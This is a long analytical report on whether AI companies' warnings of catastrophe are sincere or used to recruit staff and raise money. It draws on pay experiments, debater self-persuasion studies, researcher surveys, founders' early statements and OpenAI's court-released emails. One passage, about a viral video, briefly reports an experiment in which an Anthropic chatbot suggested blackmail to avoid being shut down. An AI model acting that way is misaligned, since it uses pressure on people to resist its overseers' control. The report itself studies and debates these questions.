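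The start-up's message took little commitment and came with no evidence of good intentions, yet applicants still gave up money after reading it. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests why. Those who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treats its workers well asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not, while feeling good about the programme made no clear difference. These are only correlations, but if they reflect the real reason, a moral mission also attracts people who don't care about the cause and just want a decent employer. An AI developer's success in recruiting with talk of catastrophic risk would then be poor evidence that its recruits share the fear.

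Lower pay would be a bad bargain for an employer if the cause attracted worse workers. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested this by founding a data-entry firm and advertising jobs in 12 American cities. They emailed further details to 1,103 people who had replied, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the versions of the email included four extra sentences explaining that some clients worked for good causes, such as education for poor children, and that the firm served those clients at cost.

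| Share who applied | Email without the good cause | Email with the good cause |
|---|---|---|
| **$11 an hour** | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| **$15 an hour** | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, three quarters of the increase produced by the extra $4 an hour. The economists then hired 170 of the applicants to record details of street photographs for up to ten days. Recruits who had read about the good cause spent 17 seconds less on each photograph (the average was about 140 seconds) and were about 2 percentage points more accurate. They also worked about 20 minutes less per day.

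Reminders on the job had a separate effect. On days when the firm told workers their client was an education charity, they took 24% less time per photograph and cut idle time between photographs by 43%, with almost no loss of accuracy. These figures come from a statistical model of the workers' behaviour, as does the estimate that a firm with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on good causes and make a profit from better recruits alone.

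An employer interested only in profit would therefore have reason to advertise a cause. Sincere and insincere employers would then both advertise one ("pool", in the terms of the previous section), so having a mission would be little evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The percentages probably don't carry over to frontier developers. The jobs lasted between a minute and a few weeks and paid little, whereas an AI researcher chooses among careers that may be worth millions of dollars. The causes were also pleasant, while a developer that talks about catastrophe is telling applicants that its product might kill people, which could drive some away. Still, the experiments make it plausible that applicants who already fear AI would accept lower pay, or work harder, for an employer that appears to share their fear. The pay and turnover of AI staff are better evidence of how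 much less pay they would accept.

### When workers see the mission as a tool

If workers read a good cause as a sign of an employer's character, they should respond badly when the cause looks like a management technique. Cassar and Meier tested this with an Italian firm in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (2021). They compared charitable donations meant to increase workers' effort with donations that had no such purpose. The donations backfired when the firm used them to increase effort, although cash bonuses used for the same purpose worked. The reaction was strongest among workers who did not care about charity. This supports Burbano's explanation, because those workers had no reason to respond to a donation except for what it showed about the firm.

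A cause can also do harm when workers accept it as sincere. In an experiment published in 2017 and cited by Hedblom and colleagues, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for small online tasks and found that social-responsibility messages led some of them to shirk. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have done something good to allow themselves something bad. The result is weak evidence that engineers would skip a safety test because their employer's mission makes them feel virtuous, and no experiment has tested that.

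Cassar and Meier's result implies that a mission helps an employer most when workers don't think the employer is using it as a tool. A developer that used concern about catastrophe cynically would therefore have a strong reason to hide this from its own staff, which makes the staff's conviction weaker evidence of their leaders' sincerity than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because staff see things that outsiders don't, and those who discover that the mission is a pretence have reason to work less hard or leave.

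### How people come to believe what they argue

This report has so far assumed that a leader either believes in the danger or pretends to. Researchers can use debating tournaments to test whether arguing for a claim changes what the speaker believes, because debaters are assigned sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. The 19 motions covered subjects such as free movement in the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies. Debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before they spoke. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning money, which gave them a reason to report their real beliefs.

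Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free zone. The two groups held the same factual beliefs on average before the draw, but after 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its side. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, and the gap was 6 points.

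Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied. Averaged over everything the economists measured, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, but it persisted. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were still 5 and 8 points. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. A prize of 50 euros instead of 5 made no clear difference. The factual gap was 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among less experienced ones, but both groups were equally biased about their side's chances.

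Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how debaters prepare. Debaters look mainly for arguments on their own side, find more of them, and don't fully allow for how one-sided their search was. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they drew. People who have to persuade others may therefore be more persuasive if they believe what they are saying.

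Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data with several other statistical methods, and the findings held. They also found that the beliefs of debaters who argued for a motion moved by about 9 points from the survey at the start of the tournament, while the beliefs of those who argued against one hardly moved. The original study had used the tournament's judges as a neutral comparison and found that both sides moved about equally, so the asymmetry depends on which comparison is used.

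Research on self-serving beliefs more generally has had mixed results. Verrina (2025) used a larger sample to repeat a well-known experiment on whether people form convenient beliefs about others, and did not find the original effect. If anything, beliefs leaned in the opposite direction. The experiment had no persuasion task, so the failed replication is not direct evidence against the debating results, but it is a reason not to assume that people believe whatever suits them.

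Suppose a founder thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but stresses the danger in job interviews because applicants respond to it. She collects arguments for the danger, repeats them for years, and comes to rate the danger much higher than she did. Her pitch is the same, but she has moved from the insincere row to the sincere one in the earlier table of four cases. She has this concern because it was useful, yet anyone who read her private diary or tested her with a perfect lie detector would find that she means what she says.

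How she came to her belief still helps predict what she will do. If investors wanted to hear that the danger was under control, and she changed her pitch to match, the same process could slowly persuade her of that instead. A record of her concern from before she had anything to sell would be better evidence that it does not depend on her business.

Developers also have to argue that they are the right people to build the technology, and self-persuasion may affect this part of their pitch more than the rest. Someone who tells investors every week that her laboratory is the careful one gets a lot of practice at finding reasons to believe it. Dan Hendrycks warned of a similar self-deception. Critics whose job is to argue that the warnings are marketing, or that the companies are reckless, can persuade themselves in the same way.

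The measured effect is small compared with such conversions. If both sides moved equally, a 7-point gap means that each debater shifted by about 3.5 points, which is too small to raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 20%. Executives may shift more because they make the same case for years, often to sympathetic listeners and with fortunes at stake. No experiment has followed people for that long.

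The debaters' side also had less effect on their donations than on their opinions. When they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, their side had no clear effect on the split before the debate and a slight effect afterwards. The online debaters may have rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated. But if the pattern is real, a leader who has talked herself into a belief may state it sincerely and still be reluctant to make sacrifices for it. This is a reason to give sacrifices more weight than sincere statements.

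### What warnings do to an audience

Critics often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some versions of this objection concern lobbying and what officials do, but a survey can test whether such talk changes what ordinary people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

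The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, reused measures from the first two. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. "Not significant" means not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| What respondents rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
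| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the last row fits the distraction claim, and it did not appear again in the larger experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. In the third, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

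These results are fairly strong evidence that frightening headlines don't push other worries out of people's minds, at least in the minutes after reading them. They are weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, listing agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't use that time to discuss discrimination in hiring.

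Different evidence is needed for the claim that fear sells, meaning that warnings of catastrophe make a developer's product seem more capable, or make the developer seem more trustworthy or a better investment. A brief search found no experiment that directly tests any of these effects, so the claim rests on plausibility and on what people infer from the companies' success.

Hoes and Gilardi come closest to testing the part about capability. Their extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But someone can believe that AI might end civilisation without expecting a particular chatbot to be good at accounting. In the second experiment, they also asked how powerful AI seemed, which is closer to the claim, but they don't report the result in the published article. The 19 outcomes they list don't include trust in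 a company, willingness to buy or willingness to invest, and the warnings came from news stories, not from a company selling a product.

In the closest experiment on an actual product, warnings slightly reduced its appeal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that warned about the flattery or its effects lowered users' trust in the system's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations, and their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18. Users also became a little less likely to say they would return, but the labels did little to stop the chatbot's advice from influencing them. Warnings that AI could escape human control could well have the opposite effect on sales, because they imply that the product is powerful, whereas flattery is a defect.

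The timing of the AI boom doesn't show that talk of extinction attracted investment. Both rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT caused both. It attracted investors because it worked, and the faster development they funded gave people more reason to worry.

Warnings could also hurt a developer by turning the public against it, and a warning is stronger evidence of sincere concern when that risk is larger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that speaking directly about extinction will not build the civil society movement needed to deal with AI's risks. If so, a chief executive can talk about extinction without much fear of starting a popular campaign to close the company, which makes such talk weaker evidence of sincere concern than it seems.

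Surveys of the general public may also miss the commercial effect, because a developer has to impress only a few thousand researchers, investors and corporate buyers, who can differ greatly from the average respondent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already, so the figure shows how alarmed a self-selected audience can be but reveals little about the event's effect on them.

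A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give investors, engineers or corporate buyers the same pitch from an AI company, adding a passage about catastrophic risk to half of the copies. They could then compare how much the investors would invest, what salary the engineers would accept or how much the buyers would pay. A third version could warn of an ordinary defect, to separate the effect of seeming dangerous from that of seeming candid.

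## Surveys and statements from before the companies existed

There are records of what some of today's AI leaders thought about AI's dangers before they had companies to promote. These are good evidence on whether they talked themselves into fearing AI. Surveys also show what AI researchers in general believed. Readers can use both to test the popular claim that the companies made up the danger to promote themselves.

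The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot. In these versions, executives talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander calls all three "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that such plots would be foolish.

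Some critics make objections that would hold even if executives had not invented the danger and had all feared it for years. Lennard (2026), for example, objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and military AI, while executives grow very rich.

### What researchers answered

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander relies on the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. He says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

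In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains how her team ran the 2023 survey and says the other rounds were very similar. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid many respondents $50 each, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

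Grace randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question to see whether the wording mattered. One version asked only about the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third. Among the 1,321 people who answered the version with no time limit or other condition, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so a minority must have given very high figures.

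If over half of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more, their median was at least 10%. Researchers may have become more worried in a year, but the wording could also explain the difference, since one version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023.

Some critics thought the 2023 results overstated the risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The usual complaint is that worried people are more likely to answer. If 15% of the invited researchers respond, and half of those put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The answers alone can't narrow this range. The 2024 round had far fewer respondents, so the range was wider unless the team also invited fewer people.

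Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably answer more often, but she has evidence that they don't account for the result. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left in annoyance when extinction came up. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and gave higher estimates, which suggests that this bias makes the published figures too low. Academics and industry researchers both had medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's claim that the worry doesn't depend on who pays the researcher.

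Critics also say the numbers mean little. Someone unused to probabilities may write 5% to mean "very unlikely", and nobody has shown that AI researchers are good at forecasting AI's effects on civilisation. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates. She values them mainly because they show that some people who work in AI are worried, which people used to deny.

The surveys also leave room for much disagreement about urgency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species. A researcher can hold that view and still put the risk at 10% when a question sets no deadline. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured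 slowing or stopping frontier development.

Researchers in the recent survey rounds may have picked up their worry from the companies, because by 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all publicly warned of extinction. The 2016 round is better evidence, because the median researcher already put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. At that time Anthropic did not exist, and OpenAI was a year old and had no widely known product.

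In an even earlier survey, which predates OpenAI, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the experts thought AI would probably match human ability by 2040–50 and would reach superintelligence within another 30 years. Müller and Bostrom added that they knew of "no compelling reason" to expect superintelligent systems to be good for humanity.

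### What the founders said early on

On October 27, 2013, Dario Amodei spent several hours discussing the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Yudkowsky and three others. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in AI. Alexander cites the conversation as proof that Amodei was worried about superintelligence long before he could profit from it.

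Amodei was usually less worried than Yudkowsky on technical points, according to MIRI's (2014) summary of their disagreements. Yudkowsky described an AI that has the goal of producing smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found that kind of failure implausible. They also expected that people could examine the inner state of a question-answering AI without much difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei doubts that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because it contained components nobody could understand from the inside.

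He did take the subject seriously. He urged MIRI to write up the reasons to care about it, and he argued that governments would listen, since NASA already paid attention to asteroids. But he also thought a leading pessimist was too pessimistic, so he was not giving "the exact same warnings" as the chief executive who now puts the chance of destruction at 10% to 25%.

In July 2017 Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. Alexander quotes him warning of an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoping that they could cooperate instead. His concern seems to have become stronger, or at least more specific, after 2013. AI improved a great deal in those years, which gave him more reason to worry. But his career also came to depend on AI safety, and he argued for it constantly, as the debaters argued for their assigned sides.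 We can't tell from his early statements how much each of these contributed.

Sam Altman's statements were blunter, but he made them closer to the founding of his company. His line about the greatest threat to humanity comes from "Machine intelligence, part 1", a February 2015 blog post he wrote while head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that a machine need not hate people to be deadly, and that more probably it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and destroys humanity while pursuing another goal that needs the same resources. In a second part, published in March, he asked governments to regulate such work. By May he was exchanging private emails with Musk about starting a laboratory, so he may already have had one in mind when he wrote the posts.

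In June 2015 he said in public that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He was probably joking, and neither a frightened man nor a careful salesman would be likely to say this. But the remark shows that he associated the danger with business opportunity from the start.

Shane Legg, one of Hassabis's two co-founders at DeepMind, finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, two years before they started the company. He ended it by arguing that careful preparation for such machines might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview he named AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen, though by then he had a start-up to promote. Hassabis's academic papers from before DeepMind are about memory and imagination in the brain and reveal little about his views on catastrophe.

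### Scientists without a company and companies without the fear

If the worry came from commercial interest, people with no such interest should worry less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects estimates from well-known people.

| Person | Position | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University scientist and campaigner | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
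| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | 10–30% |
| Yann LeCun | Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 | under 0.01% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because some people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cautions. Hinton's number also varies by source, and Alexander gives it as 10% to 50%. Still, the two scientists with the least commercial interest are about as worried as the two executives, and the least worried person worked for one of the largest companies.

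Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, so differences in expertise can't easily explain their disagreement about the risks. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about those risks. If warnings of extinction were good for business at Google, he would have had less reason to leave before giving them. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, claimed in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private.

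Independence from the companies is a matter of degree. Paul Christiano worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gains nothing obvious from saying so, but he formed his views among people who now run the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies". Alarm among many researchers is weaker evidence if they learned the arguments from one another than if they worked them out separately.

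Meta's leaders had as much money at stake as anyone, but they played down the danger. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". The journalist Cade Metz has reported that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Other technology executives also played down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven.

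These companies profited hugely from AI and had expert marketing departments. If talk of extinction had helped them sell it, they would probably have used it, so their silence is good evidence that the message doesn't help every company. But Microsoft and Meta already had customers, capital and famous names, and they had more to lose from regulation. A new laboratory had to persuade brilliant people to leave secure jobs, and talk of extinction may have helped it do that.

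LeCun's confidence deserves as much scepticism as Amodei's alarm, because both men have had salaries and shares that their stated opinions might protect. LeCun has since left Meta and runs his own AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, and he still says he isn't worried. Keeping the same opinion after changing employers is a point in favour of his sincerity, although he still has a financial interest in being unworried.

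### Invented or used

In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Grace supports the title's claim with her own memories. In 2008, while looking for the best use of her life, she tried to contact Yudkowsky about his worries. In 2009, before DeepMind existed, she stayed with people in California who shared those worries, and counted about twenty such people nearby. By the time OpenAI was founded in 2015, six years before Anthropic, she had worked at MIRI, run a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and co-founded AI Impacts.

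Her chronology shows that the companies could not have invented the worry, because it is older than they are. Her readers first replied that she had refuted the wrong claim, since the companies might still be *using* a worry they did not invent.

Another reader argued that danger is a convenient subject for an executive because talking about it doesn't sound self-serving, yet implies that the technology will be powerful enough to justify enormous investment. An executive who promises superintelligence can hardly avoid discussing risk anyway. On this view, a long-held belief in the danger may even have been a reason to start a company, because a founder who already shared the fears of researchers and donors could readily recruit those researchers and raise money from those donors. Early investors in Anthropic included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most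 influential donors.

Selection complicates the matter further, because people who fear AI usually also expect it to be enormously important, which makes them more likely than others to start an AI laboratory. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people able to start one, 50 have feared AI for years. Ten of those 50 start a laboratory, as do 20 of the other 950. Recruits and donors prefer founders who share their fears, so 8 of the 10 worried founders succeed, compared with 4 of the 20 others. The heads of two thirds of the surviving laboratories then have a long record of concern, although only 5% of the original group did.

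All eight of those founders are sincere, but their concern is common at the top of the industry partly because it was useful there. So a dated record like Amodei's is good evidence that one person's concern is real, but it can't show that the concern brings his company no advantage.

An old belief is an even weaker guide to conduct. Fear of AI led Bengio to campaign against its dangers and Amodei to build a frontier developer. People also change their minds or their emphasis. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think humanity would go extinct. His posts from 2015 would not have led a reader to expect his September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", in which the only specific drawback he mentioned was disruption to jobs.

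The timing of these shifts also counts against the simplest version of the hype theory, which is that fear attracts investors. Amodei published his most optimistic work, the 14,000-word essay "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024, when Anthropic needed a great deal of money. On that theory, he would have had more reason to emphasize the dangers. The shift fits the theory that investors want reassurance, but it also fits the possibility that Amodei was sincere and tired of being known for predicting doom.

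### What the public thinks

Alexander's third argument, that the supposed plots would be foolish, depends on how people react to warnings about AI risk. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

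However, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The foundation wants people to worry more about the risk, so it had no obvious reason to understate their concern.

The two results are compatible, because many people will agree that a catastrophe is likely if a pollster suggests it but still care more about their jobs when they have to choose. The belief seems to be widespread but shallow, and it evidently doesn't stop people from using chatbots. A developer that warns of extinction may therefore lose few customers, which would make the warning weaker evidence of sincerity than its content suggests. However, neither poll provides evidence that the warning wins customers,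 and neither measured opinions of the companies that give it.

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. If he is right about consumers, talk of extinction is poor advertising for the industry as a whole. Both accusations could still be true if all developers share the damage to AI's image but the benefit goes mainly to the developer with the best reputation for safety.

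Fear does attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about one that had flopped. It described an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Anthropic, unlike Spartz, needs people to trust the chatbot with their work.

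## Private letters, memos and court exhibits

In 2015, Altman wrote blog posts for the general public about the dangers of AI and emailed Elon Musk, whose money and name he wanted for a new laboratory. The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, in 2024. OpenAI has responded by publishing its own selections. Together, the documents show how the founders talked about the danger while recruiting staff and raising money.

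### Finding a backer and a staff

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, from the court record, an email Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, which Altman ran at the time. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

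Altman was trying to persuade Musk that people who feared AI should build it. Musk already feared it, and has since said that he backed OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. The email would have appealed to Musk whether or not Altman believed it, so it is weak evidence of Altman's beliefs. It is better evidence of how he reasoned, since he raised the possibility of stopping AI, dismissed it in one sentence, and moved on to a project that needed Musk. Anthropic's founders later justified their company in much the same way.

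In June Altman sent a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict between profit and safety. The pay scheme counts slightly in his favour, because he had no need to work one out if he only wanted to sound reassuring. Musk agreed to everything, though in November he objected that the Y Combinator shares muddied people's incentives.

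In the June email, Altman also wrote that he wanted Musk to visit once a month, or at least to support the project publicly, because that would help with recruiting. He advised holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message that starting the laboratory had made him think about the constraints the world needed. Altman may well have wanted regulation, since he had publicly asked for it in March. But he was timing the request to suit a laboratory that the rules would cover, and nobody who read only the published letter could have known that.

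By late 2015 the founders were drafting their public announcement. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire and to shift the discussion "towards being about humanity winning". He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wrote more bluntly on December 8 that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft, he admitted that the pay would be low and hoped that the best people would care more about the goal and the nonprofit structure. The founders were therefore using the mission to recruit, and said so to one another. They may also have believed in it, and nothing in these exchanges suggests that they didn't.

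On the morning of the launch, December 11, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. He asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The recruits were "all motivated by the mission", he wrote, but a raise would be a good signal that OpenAI would look after them. An hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were badly outgunned but had "right on our side".

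Altman was trying to get Musk to agree to higher pay, while Musk wanted to persuade the recruits to stay. The freelancers in Burbano's study accepted less money from an employer with a good cause, and OpenAI's first researchers seem to have done the same. But OpenAI did not count on the cause to keep them from accepting a rival's offer. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that the founding staff had each received an extra $100,000 the day after the launch, and that OpenAI had asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers.

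Musk soon heard from a critic, whose name is blacked out in the court papers, that OpenAI's plan to share its research could make AI more dangerous. The critic cited a blog post by Scott Alexander. Sutskever answered the argument in an email to his co-founders on January 2, 2016. He wrote that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

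Sutskever was persuading colleagues that they had an answer to the critic. He took a catastrophic scenario seriously in a message not meant for recruits or investors, which is some evidence that his concern was real. He also gave recruitment as a reason for a policy that his colleagues were praising in interviews as good for the world. In March Brockman wrote, in a draft answer to a fact-checker at *Wired*, that OpenAI might later hold back "a potentially dangerous technology". The founders were willing to tell the public about their safety reservation, but Brockman's draft left out the part about recruitment.

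### The dispute over control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing, and began to discuss turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a call that September. Musk said they had to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and called this "absolutely vital". Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work). Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the company, though he said his control would soon diminish.

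On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI (2024) published in full. They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They tried to persuade him to accept limits on his power by citing his own fear that Demis Hassabis could use DeepMind to create "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared this fear, and so thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

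They also wrote that Altman's stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" His co-founders had worked with him for almost two years and were still unsure of his motives, which outsiders now try to work out from interviews.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying at the nonprofit. Sutskever and Brockman had risked losing their main donor to raise the issue, so their email is better evidence of real concern than anything the founders wrote to please him. They had already raised it by August, when Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, reported to him that their one non-negotiable point seemed to be that no one person should have absolute control.

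Limiting Musk's power would also have given them more of it. They offered to give up shares and make themselves "easily firable", but such an offer is easy to make in an email. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because of the prospect of making money within two or three years.

In this email they feared a person ruling through AI, which is different from an AI that nobody can control. Founders can easily fear this of one another. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, Musk distrusted Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk. In each case the remedy left the worried person, or people he trusted, in charge. The fear may have been justified every time, but it is a poor way to tell concern from ambition, because an ambitious founder would express it too.

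In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman, trying to persuade him that OpenAI should expand, wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he said, OpenAI should put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and should try to remain a nonprofit. (It created a for-profit arm fourteen months later.) He added that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he wanted researchers to see OpenAI as a source of public good. Brockman evidently saw no conflict between fearing catastrophe and valuing the reputation that came with saying so.

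### What colleagues wrote about Altman

On April 6, 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded rival companies.

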